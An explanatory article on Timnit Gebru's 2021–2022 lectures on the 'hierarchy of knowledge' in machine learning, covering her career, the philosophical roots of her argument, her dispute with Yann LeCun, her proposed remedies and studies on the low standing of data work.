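# Timnit Gebru's lectures on the hierarchy of knowledge in machine learning

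## The lectures and what is on record of them

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru gave a lecture titled "The Hierarchy of Knowledge in Machine Learning and Related Fields and Its Consequences" at three American research institutions in 2021 and 2022. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Gebru argued that people in the field hold a mistaken view of science, in which it doesn't matter who does the research or what their position in society is. In her view, this has led them to undervalue work on data and to value contributions from physics above those from race and gender studies. She called this ranking the hierarchy of knowledge and argued that it limits the field.

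Very little of the lecture is public. Outsiders can read an abstract of four sentences and the hosts' announcements.

### Gebru's career

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family and came to the United States as a teenage refugee. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford, then worked at Apple, where she designed circuits and signal processing algorithms for products including the first iPad, according to *Timnit Gebru*, her speaker's biography for the 2020 supercomputing conference SC20. She returned to Stanford for a doctorate in computer vision, the part of machine learning that deals with images, and finished in 2017 under Fei-Fei Li. For her thesis, she used large collections of public images to learn about society. She and her colleagues estimated the income, education and voting patterns of American neighbourhoods, for instance, from the cars visible in Google Street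 View. The same biography lists "scalable annotation of images", or ways to label very large numbers of pictures, as a research interest, so she had worked on annotation as a technical problem before she lectured on its low standing.

After Stanford she joined a group at Microsoft Research in New York that studied fairness and ethics in AI. With Joy Buolamwini she published an audit of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems erred far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The Gradient's *The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru* also credits her with standards for dealing with ethical problems in datasets and models. With the computer scientist Rediet Abebe she founded Black in AI, a network to bring more Black researchers into the field. By her own count, she had been the only Black woman among some 8,500 people at the field's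 main conference in 2016.

Google hired Gebru in 2018, and she co-led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru told the Ford Foundation (2023) that Mitchell had started the team.

Gebru's time at Google ended in December 2020, in a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models that she had written with five others. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for complying and wrote that if the company refused them, she would discuss a leaving date. Google says that she resigned and the company accepted. Gebru writes in *Moving beyond the fairness rhetoric in machine learning*, the abstract of a 2021 conference talk, that Google fired her, citing an email of hers about its treatment of women and Black people. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600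 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal.

### How a machine learning system is made

The jobs whose status Gebru disputes are easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a team wants a program that identifies the make and model of a car in a street photograph, a problem close to one she worked on at Stanford.

The team needs pictures. Somebody decides where to get them, which cities and years to include, and what to throw away. Annotators then draw a box round each car and write down what it is. This is slow and takes some knowledge of cars, since two versions of the same car may differ only in the headlamps. The team sets aside some of the labelled pictures for testing and trains a model on the rest.

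The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. In training, it guesses a picture's label, and the training program measures how far the guess is from the annotator's label. The program then slightly adjusts each number to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole collection, usually many times. The team then runs the finished model on the pictures it had set aside and counts how many the model labels correctly. If it gets 870 out of 1,000 right, its accuracy is 87 per cent. A benchmark is a test set that many research groups share so that they can compare their scores.

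Data work means collecting, selecting and labelling the examples, documenting where they came from and keeping the collection in order. Model work means designing and training the learning system and raising its score. Good model work can average out annotators' scattered mistakes, but it cannot correct a mistake they make every time. If they label every pickup truck of a certain shape as a Ford, the model will learn to do the same, and it will score well on the benchmark because the test pictures have the same wrong label.

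Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, differ from this recipe in one way. They first learn to predict the next word of existing text, which nobody has to label because the correct word is already there. Developers still choose and filter that text, and in a later stage of training people write sample answers and rate the model's answers.

### Dates and hosts

Caltech was the first to book the lecture, which was to open its new Diverse Minds Seminar series on the afternoon of 6 January 2021, five weeks after Gebru left Google. A crowd stormed the US Capitol that day, and the organisers postponed the seminar "given the national situation", according to Caltech's event page, *The Hierarchy of Knowledge in Machine Learning & Related Fields* (2021). The page already includes the full abstract.

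The earliest delivery on record is the one at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, a computing research centre. The institute's *Past Seminars and Events* lists it under 9 April 2021, in the Artificial Intelligence Seminar, and its calendar entry describes a one-hour online event starting at 11 a.m. Pacific time. This was an ordinary technical series. An IBM researcher had spoken a week earlier on extracting patterns of events from text, and a talk a week later asked whether navigation programs without sight build maps. Within six weeks the series also had two speakers on how physics and machine learning can help each other.

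Caltech held its postponed seminar over Zoom on 5 October 2021, for the Caltech community only. The university's division of physics, mathematics and astronomy published the announcement in its calendar with the full abstract, including the line about physics. Caltech set up the series so that speakers from varied backgrounds could share "their science and personal journey into science". That may be one reason Gebru promises examples from her own life in the abstract, since she is first known to have used it for the Caltech booking.

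Gebru gave the last lecture at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on 22 March 2022, under the shorter title "The Hierarchy of Knowledge in Machine Learning and Its Consequences". In December 2021 she had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research outside the large technology companies. The talk was the annual lecture of UMass ADVANCE, a programme for gender and racial equity among science and engineering faculty, funded by a five-year grant of $3.1 million from the National Science Foundation. According to UMass Amherst's announcement, *Timnit Gebru to give keynote address*, the annual lecture is meant to raise awareness of diversity, equity and inclusion in those fields. The schedule in UMass Amherst's *ADVANCE Annual Lecture with Timnit Gebru* begins with a welcome and awards for faculty mentors, which left her about an hour for the lecture and questions.

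Two of the three hosts were diversity programmes, and only the Information Sciences Institute invited Gebru to a regular machine learning seminar. It is not known whether she adapted the lecture for each audience. The hosts also introduced her differently. Caltech called her the "former co-lead" of Google's team. The USC Information Sciences Institute began its speaker note with "Until she recently got fired", and UMass Amherst told its audience that Google had fired her for raising issues of discrimination.

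Gebru may have used the phrase before any of these dates. *The Hierarchy of Knowledge*, a paper on the agenda of a conference in Los Angeles in April 2026, analyses a keynote she gave at a computer science conference in 2020 and traces her reasoning to the conclusion that computing has a "hierarchy of knowledge". The paper's published summary does not name the 2020 conference. Gebru spoke at no fewer than two conferences late that year. At SC20, the supercomputing conference, she gave a workshop talk on *Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in Computer Vision*, for which the proceedings have no abstract. In December she was among the speakers at the Resistance AI Workshop at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Nothing links either appearance to the phrase, and most people would not call a workshop talk a conference keynote.

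Because we don't know which event it was, it is unclear whether Gebru formed the idea of a hierarchy before her dispute with Google or during it. SC20 took place in November 2020, when she still worked there, and the NeurIPS workshop came days after she had left. Her concern with data is certainly older. In the abstract of a talk on the University of Padua's media site, from her time at Google, she traced many problems of fairness in machine learning to decisions about how people collect and annotate data.

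### The abstract

Caltech and the Information Sciences Institute published the same text, except for an ampersand. It is just over a hundred words long, and Gebru wrote it in the first person.

Gebru opens by writing that feminist scholars and scholars of race and gender have long criticised "the view from nowhere", a phrase best known as the title of a 1986 book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. She uses the phrase to mean the assumption that science is "objective" (her quotation marks) and that scientists study the world from no particular standpoint.

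Gebru's own thesis, in the next sentence, is that the view from nowhere "has resulted in a hierarchy of knowledge" in machine learning and related fields. This hierarchy devalues some types of "work and knowledge", such as producing, annotating and collecting data, and mostly amplifies "specific types of contributions", which she does not name. She probably means work on models, since that is most of what remains once the data are ready, but this is an inference. By including "and knowledge", Gebru commits herself to the claim that people who work with data have knowledge and that the field discounts it. This goes further than saying that annotators deserve better pay and more credit, which someone could believe while thinking that annotators know nothing a model designer needs.

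She then says the same hierarchy also leads the field to value contributions from some disciplines above those from others. She gives physics as an example of a favoured discipline and race and gender studies as an example of a neglected one. The abstract puts "e.g." before each, so she is not offering a complete ranking.

In the last sentence of the abstract, Gebru says she will use examples "from my own life, education and current work" to discuss how the hierarchy "limits the field", and "potential ways forward". She doesn't give the examples or remedies in the abstract, or explain what she means by "limits". It could mean that the field builds worse systems, never asks certain questions, or drives away people who would have asked them. Each of those claims would need different evidence. On any of these readings, she is claiming that the hierarchy harms machine learning as a whole, in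 addition to any unfairness to the people it ranks low.

The abstract omits two ideas that readers of Gebru's other work may expect. She does not use the term "lived experience", meaning what people know from having been in a situation themselves, or mention the knowledge of communities outside the university. She does mention her own life, but as a source of illustrations, and she does not list such experience among the things the field devalues. Both themes come from other talks. In March 2022, the month of the UMass lecture, she spoke at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute about communities that have "specific types of knowledge" and about academics who take it "without supporting them or collaborating with them", as The Harvard Crimson reported. That September she gave a talk titled *Independent Community Rooted AI Research* at the University of Illinois. The themes fit together well, and she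 quite possibly said similar things in the hierarchy lectures, but the abstract is not evidence that she did.

### What survives of the lectures

Caltech has a recording of its seminar, but only Caltech personnel can watch it, using their university credentials. No public recording or transcript of any of the three lectures has been found. The closest thing to one is a listing on Coursalytics, a website for executive courses and speakers. Its page *Timnit Gebru* includes a video with the lecture's title but gives no host, date or working link. The title has an ampersand in the same place as Caltech's, which is weak evidence that somebody once posted the Caltech recording more widely.

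Even less is on record about the UMass lecture, since the university published a programme and a biography but no abstract. Gebru had dropped "and Related Fields" from the title by then. She may have narrowed the argument to match, or simply have wanted a shorter title.

According to Family Action Network's speaker page, *Timnit Gebru, Ph.D*, Gebru is writing a book called *The View from Somewhere*, which may give a fuller statement. Until it appears, her examples and remedies have to come from what she said and wrote on other occasions.

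## Gebru's argument, her examples and her remedies

Gebru's abstract has a premise and several conclusions, but little of the reasoning that connects them. Much of that reasoning is in her other talks and writings. Together, these sources suggest a five-step argument.

1. Scientists and engineers learn to see science as having no standpoint. Gebru states in the abstract that this view exists. That people pick it up in their education comes from her other work.
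2. People who see science this way lose sight of the choices behind a dataset, and of whoever made them. This step is a reconstruction.
3. The field therefore gives less credit to data work than to model work. Gebru states the first half of this in the abstract. That model work is the winner is an inference.
4. For the same reason, the field values disciplines that study standpoint, such as race and gender studies, below physics. Gebru states this ranking and blames the view from nowhere for it, but she doesn't explain the connection. That these disciplines suffer because they study standpoint is a reconstruction too.
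5. The field then misses problems it could have caught and answers it could have found. In the abstract, Gebru writes only that the hierarchy "limits the field".

Step two is the hardest to defend. Believing in objective science doesn't by itself make people careless about data. Experimental physicists mostly think they are describing a world that is the same for everyone, yet they devote whole careers to their instruments. Georges Charpak won a Nobel Prize in 1992 for inventing particle detectors. So Gebru needs a further premise, that people in machine learning treat data as something they find rather than something somebody made. If the pictures are already on the internet, gathering them looks like a chore that takes no special knowledge.

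She came close to saying this in her conversation with the Ford Foundation. She said people assume that data from the internet must represent everybody's point of view, whereas everyone knows that an archive reflects its curator. Other researchers had the same worry. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020) proposed studying the "unspoken labor" behind machine learning datasets so that outsiders could challenge the choices, not just see them.

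Incentives alone could also explain the low standing of data work. A researcher may be able to raise a score on an existing benchmark in weeks, while a careful new dataset can take years. Gebru evidently thinks both incentives and philosophy matter, since she called a July 2022 talk at UCLA's mathematics institute *Institutional incentive structures and problematic paradigms in AI research*. But if incentives are the main cause, persuading engineers that science is done from a standpoint would change little.

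### Where the first step comes from

*Scientific Objectivity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains Nagel's "view from nowhere" in stages. People first notice that things cause their perceptions. They then realise that the same qualities also affect other things, and exist when nobody perceives them, so what a thing is really like need not resemble how it appears. Finally, they try to describe the thing independently of any perspective. The idea is attractive because it offers a way to decide between conflicting viewpoints. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermometer measures its temperature independently of how it feels to either. Nagel himself thought that no such description could capture what it is like to have an experience.

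Feminist philosophers made a different complaint, that scientists claim a view from nowhere without having one. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) argued that all knowledge comes from a particular and partial position. She called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere "the god trick" and contrasted it with "the view from a body". She still wanted a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world", and did not conclude that every account is as good as any other. The excerpts in Real Life's *The God Trick* show that she thought relativism repeated the mistake she was attacking, because someone who declares all positions equal is also claiming to stand nowhere in particular.

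Sandra Harding used Haraway's definition of feminist objectivity as "situated knowledges" as the epigraph of an essay on what she called strong objectivity. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) argued that ordinary scientific checks catch the biases on which researchers differ but miss the assumptions they all share. In the car example, laboratories using a benchmark with the same mislabelled pickup truck would all confirm one another's results. To make science more objective, Harding proposed examining researchers' assumptions as critically as the evidence and starting from the lives of people outside the group that usually does the research. Kukla (2008) similarly summarizes standpoint theory as the view that people in different positions have different access to objective truths, and that some positions give better access than others.

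Standpoint theorists often began with women's experience of caring work, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*. Annotation resembles caring work in that other people depend on it and seldom think about it.

It is unclear how much Gebru took from each of these writers. In *Race and Gender*, a chapter she wrote in 2019 for an Oxford handbook on AI ethics, she criticizes the "view from nowhere" and cites Sarah Stitzlein, who had written about science classrooms. In a 2025 interview she credited the phrase to Haraway. Nagel and Harding are part of the idea's background, but she mentions neither in these two discussions of it.

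In the chapter, Gebru also writes that "there are no such things as meritocracy and objectivity", a stronger claim than Haraway or Harding would accept. Yet Stitzlein, whom she then quotes, keeps the word "objectivity" and ties it to scientists' responsibility for their results. Gebru's own work needs some idea of objectivity, because without one an audit could not establish that a system fails more often on one group than on another. The most sensible reading is that she rejects the claim to neutrality but still thinks some accounts are more accurate than others.

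### Examples from her life and writing

Gebru promised examples from her own life, and the likeliest one is in her memoir, *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*. Publishers Weekly announced the book in July 2024 as *The View from Somewhere*, and Brittle Paper reported the new title and a publication date of 16 February 2027. According to her publisher, Simon & Schuster, the young Gebru loved science and mathematics partly because she believed they were "reliably objective safe spaces". She had fled the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea as a girl. Through school, Stanford and her jobs in industry, she came to suspect that technology had some of the injustices she had met elsewhere. This is the publisher's description, and the book may put it differently.

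Gebru described her engineering education to Navaroli (2025) in *Through to Thriving*, a podcast interview for Tech Policy Press. Her classes kept her so busy with technical details that she had no time to ask what she was building or for whom. Teachers mentioned in passing that the military had paid for various inventions, but nobody treated this as something to discuss. She knew of no scholars who studied such questions, although whole fields did. She also said that she had liked mathematics and physics and still found them fun, so her complaint about the standing of physics doesn't come from a dislike of the subject.

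In the same interview she said that people in the West learn about science and technology "as being from no one's point of view". They come to see self-driving cars as the natural successor to horses and steam engines, rather than as something that somebody with money decided to build. In the 2021 abstract, Gebru used the view from nowhere to explain why the field ranks some knowledge low, but by 2025 she was using it mainly to explain why people accept the plans of rich companies as inevitable.

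*Race and Gender* has more examples, and two are especially useful for the later steps. The first comes from law. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid sued General Motors for discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that because the company hired women and Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women. But it did not hire Black people as secretaries or women for factory jobs, so Black women could get neither. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case to explain intersectionality, the idea that race and gender can combine to produce a disadvantage that neither explains alone. Software testers can make the judges' mistake by checking results for women and for darker-skinned people separately. Gebru and Buolamwini avoided it in their audit by looking at gender and skin color together. A neglected discipline thus supplied a method of measurement, the kind of contribution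 step four needs.

The second example comes from genetics. By 2009, fewer than one per cent of several hundred genome studies had included Africans. A mutation that is rare among Europeans may be common in Africa, so a researcher who has only European data can mistake it for something unusual and draw the wrong conclusion. The example supports step five well, because the skewed data lead to bad science as well as to medicines that work badly for the people left out.

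Gebru's best-known example in the chapter is less conclusive. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. No officer had checked the original. Gebru gives several causes: researchers concentrate on languages that matter to them, training text contains stereotypes of Arabs as terrorists, people trust machines too readily, and the authorities watch Palestinians more closely than others. She writes that the mistake would be hard to imagine if Palestinians and other Arabic speakers had dominated the field. That is plausible, since such researchers would probably have tested common greetings, but nobody can check it. The people who did dominate the field might also have avoided the error by paying for more examples of Palestinian Arabic.

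### The exchange with Yann LeCun

Six months before the Caltech seminar was due, Gebru had a public argument that touched on most of these steps. It began with PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one. PULSE looks through the faces another model can generate to find one that would match the pixelated picture if shrunk. Many faces would match, but the program returns only one. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

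Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner (computing's highest honour), wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He added that training the same system on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru replied that she was sick of this framing and wrote, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She asked him to listen to people from marginalised communities and to scholars such as Ruha Benjamin, who studies race and technology at Princeton, and pointed him to a tutorial she had just given with Emily Denton.

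LeCun answered that he had made no such reduction and had been talking about this one system. In messages collected by The Gradient, he listed five sources of societal bias: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. He thought data had become the main source because newer systems learn features from raw pictures, whereas engineers used to choose them by hand and put their own biases into the choice. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the system each category equally often during training.

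LeCun had a good case on PULSE itself. The Duke team added a note to their paper saying that the underlying model generates white faces much more often than others. They cited a study in which 72.6 per cent of generated faces were white and 10.1 per cent Black, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020).

But several researchers pointed out to him that a program's design can make a skew in the data worse. Suppose 70 of every 100 faces that fit a pixelated picture are white. With the same data, a program that picks one of those faces at random will return a white face 70 per cent of the time, while one that always returns the most common kind will return a white face every time.

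Gebru's objection was wider than this. VentureBeat reported that she said in the tutorial that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", and that engineers could not avoid the fact that it is also about society. A face recognition system that worked equally well on everyone could still help a government persecute a minority, and rebalancing the pictures would not prevent that.

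LeCun blamed the data, but he and Gebru, who would soon lecture on the neglect of data work, disagreed about what data was. LeCun treated it as an input with a known fault and a technical fix, and he suggested that the engineers who build products need to be more careful with it than researchers do. That is close to the ranking Gebru describes, in which researchers design the models and leave the care of data to others. She thought the choice of pictures could not be separated from decisions about what to build and whom it would affect.

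The dispute then shifted to LeCun's tone. He ended a 17-message thread by asking for a discussion in "a non-emotional and rational manner". Critics thought it condescending to lecture a Black woman on her own area of expertise and then tell her to calm down. His defenders thought he had been patient and argued in good faith. A few days later he wrote that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry that the way he communicated had become the story. Gebru replied that it had become the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". LeCun left Twitter soon afterwards, asking people to stop attacking her and his other critics.

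Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, read the exchange as a dispute over whether lived experience counts as knowledge in machine learning. They place Gebru close to a doctrine, described by the sociologist Robert Merton, that members of a group have privileged access to knowledge about it. They see LeCun as defending a boundary that excludes such knowledge. They add that Gebru had co-written a paper warning that models can reproduce the biases in datasets, which agrees with LeCun's first message.

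Their reading fits her appeal to "us people from marginalized communities" better than it fits the rest of what she wrote. She also referred LeCun to a tutorial and to published scholars, and he could have learned from both without taking a view on lived experience. The exchange therefore better illustrates her complaint that machine learning researchers ignore certain disciplines, though one argument on Twitter can't show how common that is.

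### What she would change

Gebru's remedy for the first step is education. In *Race and Gender* she wants science courses to cover how people's experiences have shaped technology, and in 2025 she said she would like to write an alternative curriculum for engineering students. Most of her other proposals concern how researchers work and who gets paid and credited for the work.

Gebru worked out her most detailed remedy with the historian Eun Seo Jo. In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), they argue that machine learning needs a specialism in collecting and annotating data, and that archives provide a model for it. Machine learning researchers often start from whatever text or pictures are easy to get, whereas an archive starts from a mission statement about what to preserve. At the Hoover Archives in California, a committee sets the mission and turns it into a collecting policy. Archivists then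 judge whether a collection is worth having, by its rarity and authenticity among other things, before going through the individual documents and discarding what is irrelevant or too private. They also record their decisions, so that later users can find out why something is there. Jo and Gebru call this much review "unheard of in ML data collection".

They want full-time staff to do this work, partly for ethical reasons. An archivist who breaks the profession's code can lose membership of a professional body. That gives archivists a reason to refuse an employer who wants to cut corners, and some support if they do.

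Jo and Gebru also look at who chooses the labels. Annotators hired online usually pick from a fixed list, so they can't report that the list is wrong. They contrast this with Mukurtu, software that lets Indigenous communities store their own photographs and documents, describe them in their own words and decide who may see them. This is the closest Gebru comes in the paper to the claim, implied in the abstract, that people who do data work know things the model's designers don't.

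Jo and Gebru used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a test case. OpenAI had gathered the model's training text by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes, which gave eight million documents. Reddit's American users leaned young, urban and male. Jo and Gebru suggest a companion collection of American English from people who write little online. Staff would list the missing groups, look for community archives that already held suitable material, and send recording kits or interviewers to rural areas and immigrant neighbourhoods. A committee including outside experts would rule on sensitive material.

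Jo and Gebru did not build this collection, so nobody knows how it would have affected the model. They admit that their approach is expensive, may not work for very large datasets, and gives curators a good deal of power. Size is a bigger problem now, because developers train models on far more text than GPT-2 was trained on. But companies can still follow some of the advice at that scale, since they can state what a dataset is for and record how they chose the sources without having somebody read every page.

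At DAIR, Gebru tried to change who counts as a researcher. Her main example is Meron Estifanos, who has spent her career working on behalf of refugees in the Sinai. Estifanos has no technical training in AI, but she knows how AI systems harm refugees and how people use social media to watch and harass them, since she is often a target herself. In a talk at Stanford in May 2022, Gebru said that a researcher would ordinarily extract this knowledge and publish papers, and Estifanos would get nothing. *Ethical AI Requires Institutional and Structural Change* (Stanford HAI, 2022) reports that DAIR instead made her a research fellow, with a salary and, in Gebru's words, "her name on the work". The arrangement is fairer, and it could also lead to better research, because a paid colleague can object to a badly chosen question before the team collects any data, which someone interviewed only once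 usually can't do.

Another fellow, Raesetje Sefala, grew up in a South African township. She led a project that uses satellite images to draw the boundaries of townships, so that residents have evidence of how their conditions compare with those in the suburbs. Sefala fits well one of the new ideals of the scientist proposed in *After Mr. Nowhere* (Harding, 2015), a researcher "strategically located inside her research world". DAIR also employs labour organisers, as well as computer scientists and sociologists. Gebru called the institute "distributed" because she wanted researchers to be able to stay in their own communities instead of moving to a few rich centres.

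Gebru also wants academics to publish more slowly. The Harvard Crimson reported that at Radcliffe in March 2022 she complained of "the publishing rat race", and at Stanford she spoke of pursuing questions with no immediate benefit. Her stated reason was researchers' health, but slower publishing would probably help data work more than model work, since careful data collection rarely fits between two conference deadlines. At Radcliffe she added that students, adjuncts and others without tenure need "a lot more power to push back". In the remarks the newspaper quoted, she did not explain how universities should give them that power.

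Her most contentious remedy is to stop pursuing general-purpose models. "There is a push for generality in machine learning," she said at Stanford. "I'm totally against that: we have to work context by context, community by community." Her example in the 2025 interview was Lesan, a small company founded by the DAIR fellow Asmelash Teka Hadgu, which makes language technology for a few Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. Gebru says that it outperforms the large companies' products because its founder knows the communities and cares about quality. Such a firm struggles to survive because a customer who needs ten languages will go to a company that covers all ten, even badly. DAIR is therefore working with partners on a federation of small African firms that would each keep to the languages they know.

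The same approach has led Gebru to new research questions. DAIR and a group called Whose Knowledge? began by looking at why Wikipedia is so poor in many languages, and found that editors lacked basic tools such as keyboards and spell checkers. They then asked whether a written encyclopedia was the right form for people who pass on knowledge by speaking, and started to study what an oral one might look like. An engineer from another background could have thought of this, but Gebru had an obvious reason to, because her grandmother spoke only Tigrinya and could neither read nor write.

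It is much less clear whether small models are the best way to answer such questions. In the interview, Gebru gave no figures for Lesan's advantage. Developers have meanwhile moved much further towards general models, which have a technical advantage. A model trained on many languages can apply some of what it learns from languages with plenty of text to those with little. A team that works only on Tigrinya doesn't get that help and has to make up for it with better data and better knowledge of the language.

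## Whether machine learning ranks work and disciplines as Gebru says

When Gebru was lecturing, machine learning did give data work a lower standing than model work, and several studies from those years support her. Whether the field ranks physics above race and gender studies is much less certain. It may well do so, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Data work at the time of the lectures

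The most direct evidence comes from interviews that Google researchers held between May and July 2020 with 53 people who were building AI systems for purposes such as cancer diagnosis, lending and wildlife protection. Nearly all of them worked in India, the United States or Nigeria, or on projects there. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) report the findings in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, whose title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Interviewees said that models brought citations, jobs and prestige, whereas improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded. Clients were reluctant to pay for careful data collection. University courses had mostly used small, clean datasets, which prepared interviewees poorly, since 74 per cent of them had to collect data from scratch.

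The researchers also counted "data cascades", their name for problems in data that build up and do damage later. For example, a team might train a model to detect eye disease on clean images, then see it fail in a clinic because of specks of dust. Of the people interviewed, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3 per cent two or more. These figures don't measure how much teams valued data, since even a team that valued it highly could have a cascade if, for example, the wind moved a traffic camera.

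The researchers found interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts, and could not watch anyone work because of the pandemic. They spoke only to people in areas where mistakes can do serious harm. Many interviewees said that teams building consumer systems, such as those for advertising, typically aim for only 70 to 75 per cent accuracy, so those teams may take even less care over data.

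Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) looked instead at what researchers publish. For *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, they read 114 papers that introduced computer vision datasets between 1994 and 2020, including those behind 13 datasets with more than 4,000 citations each. Although all of these papers introduced datasets, 97 also presented a new algorithm, and only 15 were entirely about the dataset. Many authors also did not maintain their data for long. Of the 69 papers that printed a web address for the dataset, 46 had one that still worked.

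Authors wrote even less about the annotators. Sixty-three of the datasets relied on human annotation, but only five of their papers gave the annotators' demographics and four reported whether they were paid. One team advertised that its dataset had cost less than $250.

One can read some of these figures more kindly. The dataset was the main contribution in 59 of the papers, against 53 for a method, so computer vision did publish and cite work on data. Some authors may also have added an algorithm only to show that their dataset was usable. The coding also required judgement. Scheuerman classified most of the papers, and the team checked samples of one another's work but did not calculate how often they agreed. All three researchers had ties to the dispute, since they worked at Google at the time and Denton had given the 2020 tutorial with Gebru.

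In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences, noting each quality that the papers' authors presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96 papers, generalisation (doing well on new examples) in 89 and novelty in 77. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained, with a kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but they agreed much better on which values were most common overall.

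These results don't show directly that models outrank data, because better data can also raise performance and a new dataset is also novel in a sense. Whether the results support that ranking depends on what researchers mean by "novel". The opinion paper *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) noted that conferences hardly ever defined the word and suggested that people mostly read it as a demand for a new algorithm or model.

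### A conference track for datasets

NeurIPS created a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021, the year of the first lectures. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, by the track's founders, Vanschoren and Yeung, opens with "There are no good models without good data" and cites the Google interviews for that sentence. The track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174 (Vanschoren and Yeung, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*). In 2025 it received 1,995 (NeurIPS, *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs*, 2025). The main programme was still about eleven times as large, with 21,575 submissions (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025).

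Dataset papers have also gained formal standing at NeurIPS. According to the conference's *Datasets and Benchmarks*, they had separate proceedings in 2021 but have appeared in the main proceedings since 2022. The datasets track accepted 36 per cent of submissions in its first year and 25.3 per cent in 2024. The main programme accepted 25.8 per cent in 2024, so a dataset paper is no longer an easy way into the conference.

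People who run the track still think algorithms get more attention than datasets. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues wrote in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* in 2025 that algorithmic innovation "often takes center stage". Lora Aroyo was also one of the Google interviewers, so this isn't quite independent support. When NeurIPS surveyed 851 of that year's dataset authors, a quarter wanted better reviews, and some complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact.

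In 84 per cent of the papers the track accepted in 2025, authors introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or other evaluation. For 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets, explaining that datasets remain central but not as "endpoints in themselves". Authors must now state what claims about a model their data can support, and a large collection published without such an account may fall outside the track's scope. The rule resembles the mission statement that Jo and Gebru wanted collections to start from. It fits the rest of their comparison with archives less well, since archivists keep many things for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

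### The people who do the labelling

The track helps people who write papers, and most annotators don't write them. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry in which small groups of researchers and developers, mostly in rich countries, write the categories and instructions, and workers in poorer countries apply them. The workers often have low wages, insecure jobs and little legal protection, and their employers treat the instructions as correct. This description comes from earlier research, so it shows that scholars still see a hierarchy in 2026 but isn't a new measurement of one.

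In their own project, Gao and colleagues brought journalists and activists together to label news reports of gender-related violence in several languages. Participants discussed the labels with one another. The group had to limit how much context it considered and settle for what Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus". The organisers also found it hard to reward people's work without turning a shared project into a transaction. Annotators can evidently help to design the categories, at least when they know the subject. But most of the organisers had spent five years working with activists in this area, and a company that needs a large number of labels quickly can't do the same.

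DAIR helps run the Data Workers' Inquiry, which applies Gebru's remedy to annotators. With academic support, data workers investigate their own working conditions, choosing the research questions themselves rather than answering somebody else's survey. Since they take part by choice, their accounts are better evidence of how bad conditions can get than of how common bad conditions are.

AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers, and pay them far more than people who label street scenes or screen violent posts. So employers don't hold all annotation in low regard, but they mostly pay extra for qualifications that already had high standing outside machine learning. A Kenyan moderator who has learned to recognise a local insult also knows something the model's designers don't, but has no formal qualification for that knowledge.

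Models now do part of the routine work. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, covers model-generated labels, synthetic examples and verdicts as well as data from people. This shift could leave human annotators with the harder cases and raise their standing, or it could eliminate many of their jobs.

The hierarchy therefore now exists partly within data work. A researcher who builds a good test set can publish it at the field's main conference on nearly equal terms with other research, but the people who label the examples have gained much less.

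### Physics and gender studies

Testing Gebru's claim about how machine learning ranks disciplines requires different evidence. This would include which fields machine learning researchers cite and hire from, how this has changed, and how they rate equally good work from different departments. No such comparison seems to exist for physics and gender studies.

Some of the evidence for Gebru's view comes from the studies of data and values. Birhane and colleagues looked specifically for ethical principles in 100 papers and found no mention of justice, autonomy or respect for persons. In 68 papers the authors mentioned no societal need that their work might meet, and in 98 they mentioned no possible harm. Scheuerman and colleagues found that dataset authors often wrote about bias, but usually meant things like lighting or a photographer's taste. Only one dataset, which Buolamwini and Gebru had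 made for their audit, came with an explicit warning that skewed data could lead to discrimination.

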